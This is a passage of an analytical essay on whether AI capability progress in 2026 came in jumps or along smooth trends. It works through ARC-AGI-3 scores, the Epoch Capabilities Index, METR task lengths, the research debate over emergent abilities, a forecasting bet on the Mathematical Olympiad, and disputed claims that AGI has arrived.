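Sarma and colleagues think forecasting is useful, but they would rather ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures than when AGI will arrive. They suggest that governments choose specific signs that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Observers can track both from year to year and would notice a jump in either, although the companies that do AI research have the best data on it.

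## Jumps and smooth trends in recent AI results

People can cite GPT-6 Astra as evidence of a jump or of steady progress, depending on the measure. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's best score rose from under 1% in April 2026 to between 63% and 100% in September, depending on the test setup. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, Astra was only about three months ahead of the trend.

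### The same models on two measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what each action does and how to win, then use those lessons on later levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that at least two people without special training have solved every game, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

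ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves) and 99.9% with an adapter that helps it remember its earlier reasoning. Most of the other scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the one for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's July 2026 newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The index values up to August are from Epoch AI's published data, and the last two are from its newsletter of 11 November.

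| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% or 99.9% | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.7% | 174 |

Among OpenAI's models alone, scores jumped from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, but Anthropic's Opus 5 scored between the two. Christiano's claim that slightly weaker versions usually come first fits the field as a whole better than it fits any one company.

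The index would not have helped anyone predict the ARC-AGI-3 scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, well within its margin of error, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even when general capability follows a smooth trend, models can therefore differ greatly in a particular ability.

### How the scoring rule affects the jump

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule makes weak players look very weak. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and an AI system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, one that takes three times as many scores 11%, and one that never finishes scores 0%.

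Later levels also count for more. Each level is weighted by its number, so the first level of a seven-level game is worth only 1/28 of the total. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in each of two games but scored only 2.04% on one and 0.15% on the other.

These two features can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. The figures below are for four invented models playing a game with seven levels.

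| Model | Levels finished | Actions compared with people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 times as many | 0.4% |
| Second | 3 | Twice as many | 5% |
| Third | 5 | 1.5 times as many | 24% |
| Fourth | 7 | The same number | 100% |

Each model finishes two more levels than the one before it, but three quarters of the total gain comes in the last step.

However, the rule probably doesn't account for the whole jump. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, although before the launch it had expected AI systems to need many more actions even in games they could solve. With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If models tend either to play efficiently or to fail, squaring the ratio matters less, and much of the rise must come from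 models understanding games that earlier ones did not.

### Three weeks or two and a half years ahead

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and this method gives very different answers here. The score rose by 7.35 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out 11 weeks later. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 82 more weeks to reach 62.7%. Astra reached it in eight weeks, about 17 months early.

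A straight line is a poor choice for a score that must stay between 0% and 100%. The S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's index suggests comparing odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. GPT-5.5's odds were 0.0043, Sol's were 0.084, and Astra's, with the standard harness, were 1.68. The odds rose about 20-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol in 11 weeks, and about 20-fold again from Sol to Astra in eight.

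| Assumed trend | Astra's lead at 62.7% | Astra's lead at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points every week | 17 months | 2½ years |
| The same multiplication of the odds every week | 3 weeks | 6 months |

None of these comes near the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. A trend based on two models is also too short to make any of the four figures very reliable. In July, Alberto extended the rising scores by eye and expected models to reach the top of the test by the end of the year. His forecast was too cautious by only months.

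### What the adapter changes

Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long sessions. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and were at least 96.7% with the adapter.

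On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter and finished 3.7 times as fast.

The gap between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% in OpenAI's comparison reflects both a new model and a better memory. Changing the model while keeping the standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and adding the adapter raised it to 99.9%. Sol might also have done better with an adapter.

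It is debatable which of Astra's scores is more meaningful. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people playing these games keep track of their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people.

The result also supports the idea that one weak ability can hold back several strong ones. Nobody retrained Astra between the two tests, so it already had the skill to explore and plan, and better memory let it use that skill.

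### From noticing to understanding to planning

The reasons for failure changed more gradually than the scores. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with correct strategies, and people checked the findings. Both models usually identified what an action did but could not work out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that, to copy a target pattern, it should turn the container before pouring.

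The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Pong, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Sometimes they finished a level by luck despite misunderstanding the rules, then did badly on the next level because of the same misunderstanding.

According to the ARC Prize findings that Alberto describes, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always figured out how a game worked but lost later, when it had to combine several things it had learned into a long plan. Alberto concluded that reaching 50% now required better supporting software, not greater intelligence. Astra's results with the adapter partly support this conclusion, but Astra also scored above 50% without the adapter.

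Astra could do both parts of the job. It kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game, and used these notes to choose exact sequences of moves. To finish the harder levels, a player must notice effects, infer rules and carry out plans. These are separate steps, and the score stayed low until all three were good enough.

A commenter on Alberto's post argues that companies always beat such tests by training models on large collections of similar games, which defeats the purpose of testing how models handle unfamiliar ones. Such training could explain part of Astra's gain, since ARC Prize has made some of the games public and developers knew the format.

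A trick specific to ARC-AGI-3 can't easily explain why Astra also improved so much elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for Sol. On a test of exploiting software flaws discovered in the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. But Astra hardly improved on some other tests, rising from 59.9% to 60.3% in life sciences and from 72.7% to 74.1% on one programming test. Its largest gains were mostly in long tasks that involve trying things and reacting to the results.

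### The trend on the Epoch index

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that held the record on its index when they came out. Since September 2024 the line has risen by about 14 points a year, so each point represents a little under a month of progress.

The line predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, when Astra came out and scored 169. Astra was therefore 3.7 points, or just over three months, ahead of the line. Epoch AI expected nine out of ten record-setting models to fall within a range that reached 170.8 on that date, so Astra's score was high but not exceptional.

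Claude Fable 5.2 is a stronger candidate for a jump. It scored 174 on 9 November, compared with about 167.9 on the trend line for that date, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. The top of the expected range was 173.9, so the score may be outside the range only because of rounding.

Fable 5.2 is five points ahead of Astra, a gain that would take a little over four months at the usual rate. The two models came out just over two months apart, so the record rose about twice as fast as normal. Progress may be speeding up, but two models are too little evidence to conclude that it is.

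These sums also use inexact scores. Claude Opus 5's score of 161.6, for instance, could plausibly be anything from 158.9 to 164.7. Globaia, which charts the data, notes that earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new models and recalculates the index. The trend line uses data from before Astra's release, so some of Astra's lead could come from such a recalculation.

An earlier change on the same index is easier to interpret. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until then the highest score had been rising by about 6 points a year. One of the new models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, compared with the 132.6 predicted from the earlier trend. The difference equals seven or eight months of progress at the old rate, but the score was still within the range expected from that trend.

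The new method did more to speed up progress than to cause an immediate jump. When the first reasoning models came out in 2024, the new trend line was less than 5 points above the old one. By September 2026, it was about 20 points above where the old one would have been. Reasoning models mainly made the trend steeper, even though one could reasonably call them a new kind of system.

### Longer tasks

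METR's measure of task length, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, has also risen faster in recent years. METR revised its tasks and calculations in January 2026, and its new figures show a doubling time of about four and a third months since 2023. At that rate, agents would go from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in less than two years, instead of the roughly three years it would take at seven months per doubling.

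These figures are a poor guide to whether a particular model was a jump. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but its 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. The upper bound is about 16 times the lower, a difference of four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the recent rate. A model could be a year ahead of the trend and METR might not be able to tell. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough that the best agents failed them.

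Epoch AI uses the logarithm of METR's measure to test whether the speed of progress has changed, because steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the same data were plotted in hours, they would appear to rise sharply at the end.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers had argued about misleading scores for years before ARC-AGI-3. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many cases where scores stayed near zero or random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. In arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no problems right, and accuracy began to climb at about 13 billion parameters.

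Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two scores that gave no credit for being nearly right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for sums with some correct digits, accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

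As with long tasks, one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only 33% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 77% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's score can rise steeply without a steep change inside the model. The steep rise can still matter, because some uses require a fully correct answer, as when an accountant adds up a total. The proportion of fully correct sums is therefore the better measure of whether a model can add now, although partial credit is better for predicting when it will be able to.

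Some jumps remain even when results are scored on a smoother scale. Rosie Zhao and colleagues investigated one reason in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many copies of small models that were identical except for their random starting values. On some tasks, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer problems than those in training and one that had not. The probability that a model would end up in the successful group rose gradually with its size.

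Suppose that 10% of medium-sized models learn such a method and 90% of large ones do. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from failure to success. Training a hundred of each would show that the chance of success rises with size, but also that few models half-learn the method. Individual models differ sharply, although a gradual change explains how often they learn the method. In Adler's terms, that would be a superficial difference in kind with an element of chance.

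AI companies can't afford to train a hundred copies of their largest model, so each point on a graph of leading models represents a single training run. The ARC-AGI-3 scores mostly split into a high group and a low group. Of the 15 results in ARC Prize's list from 2 September to 17 November 2026, six are above 96% and seven are at or below about 10%. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 72.4%, fall in between.

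Results on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, make the split more striking. Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.55% respectively. The models differ in size, training and possibly test setup, so the gap may not be due to chance. Still, two models can score almost the same on one test of abstract reasoning when only one of them can learn an unfamiliar game.

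### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed to bet on whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In their discussions, which began in 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so he made the better forecast.

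Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be right about AI progress should have raised their confidence in Yudkowsky from 50% to about 67% after the gold result. If no system had won gold, their confidence in him should have fallen only to about 48%, because both men had expected that outcome. The result was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but Christiano could still easily be right in general.

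It is also weak evidence of a jump. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one below that year's gold medal cutoff, although they took up to three days on some problems and human contestants get four and a half hours per session. Slightly weaker systems therefore came first, as Christiano's theory predicts. Both men underestimated the speed of progress, and their forecasts didn't distinguish fast progress from sudden progress. A better test would have been for them to forecast the size of the gap between one year's best score and the next year's.

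### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers thought AI had become general well before Astra. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. They pointed out that no person is perfect, knows every subject or can do everything, so we should not demand this of machines. They cited the models' success at holding conversations, winning Olympiad medals and helping with research. They also noted that general intelligence varies in degree among people too.

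Their conclusion depends on judging intelligence by breadth and performance. Definitions based on efficient learning do not support it, as Aguilera Briones found for earlier models. Astra weakens this objection because it learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people did. But the objection still applies if we count the enormous amount of data and computing power used to train Astra beforehand.

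Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected AGI to arrive at a point everyone would recognise. He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one.

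This is what we would expect if people apply different cut-offs to a vague word. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a remark from The New Stack in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. He can consistently believe that AGI has no exact starting date and that it has already begun. But his company benefits when people believe that its products have reached a historic milestone, so his opinion is not independent evidence that they have.

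ARC Prize, which sells no AI models, describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim that it is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people learn to do has neither. Doing well on the games shows that Astra has something AGI would need, but ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

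Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two sceptical replies. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also doubts there will ever be a single test for something general. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that a high score by itself shows only that a system is good at a particular test, not that it belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

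Johnson is right that the score alone can't show whether Astra differs in kind from earlier models. To show that it does, researchers would have to identify what Astra has that earlier models lack and find out whether a gradual change explains it. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Sol suggest that at least part of the difference is gradual, because each model could carry out more of the necessary steps than the one before.

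Johnson also objects to one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. What counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. Even if we accept the definition, Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of business automation, makes it hard to argue that Astra meets it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

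A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, compared the claims with proposed tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It also notes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who had declared that "AGI has arrived", named a definition or a standard of evidence. Some proposed tests have clear pass marks. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

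The AGI Society adds that people should not credit one system with what several can do. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. If we count everything a company's systems can do between them, AGI will seem to arrive earlier than if we require one system to do it all.

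Claude Fable 5.2 renewed the argument in November. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, called it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", as reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Jagged" refers to the uneven profile that makes a single verdict difficult. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One research group's work is a small sample of human jobs, but it shows that a record on a general scale, or a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games, does not guarantee that a system can replace a colleague.
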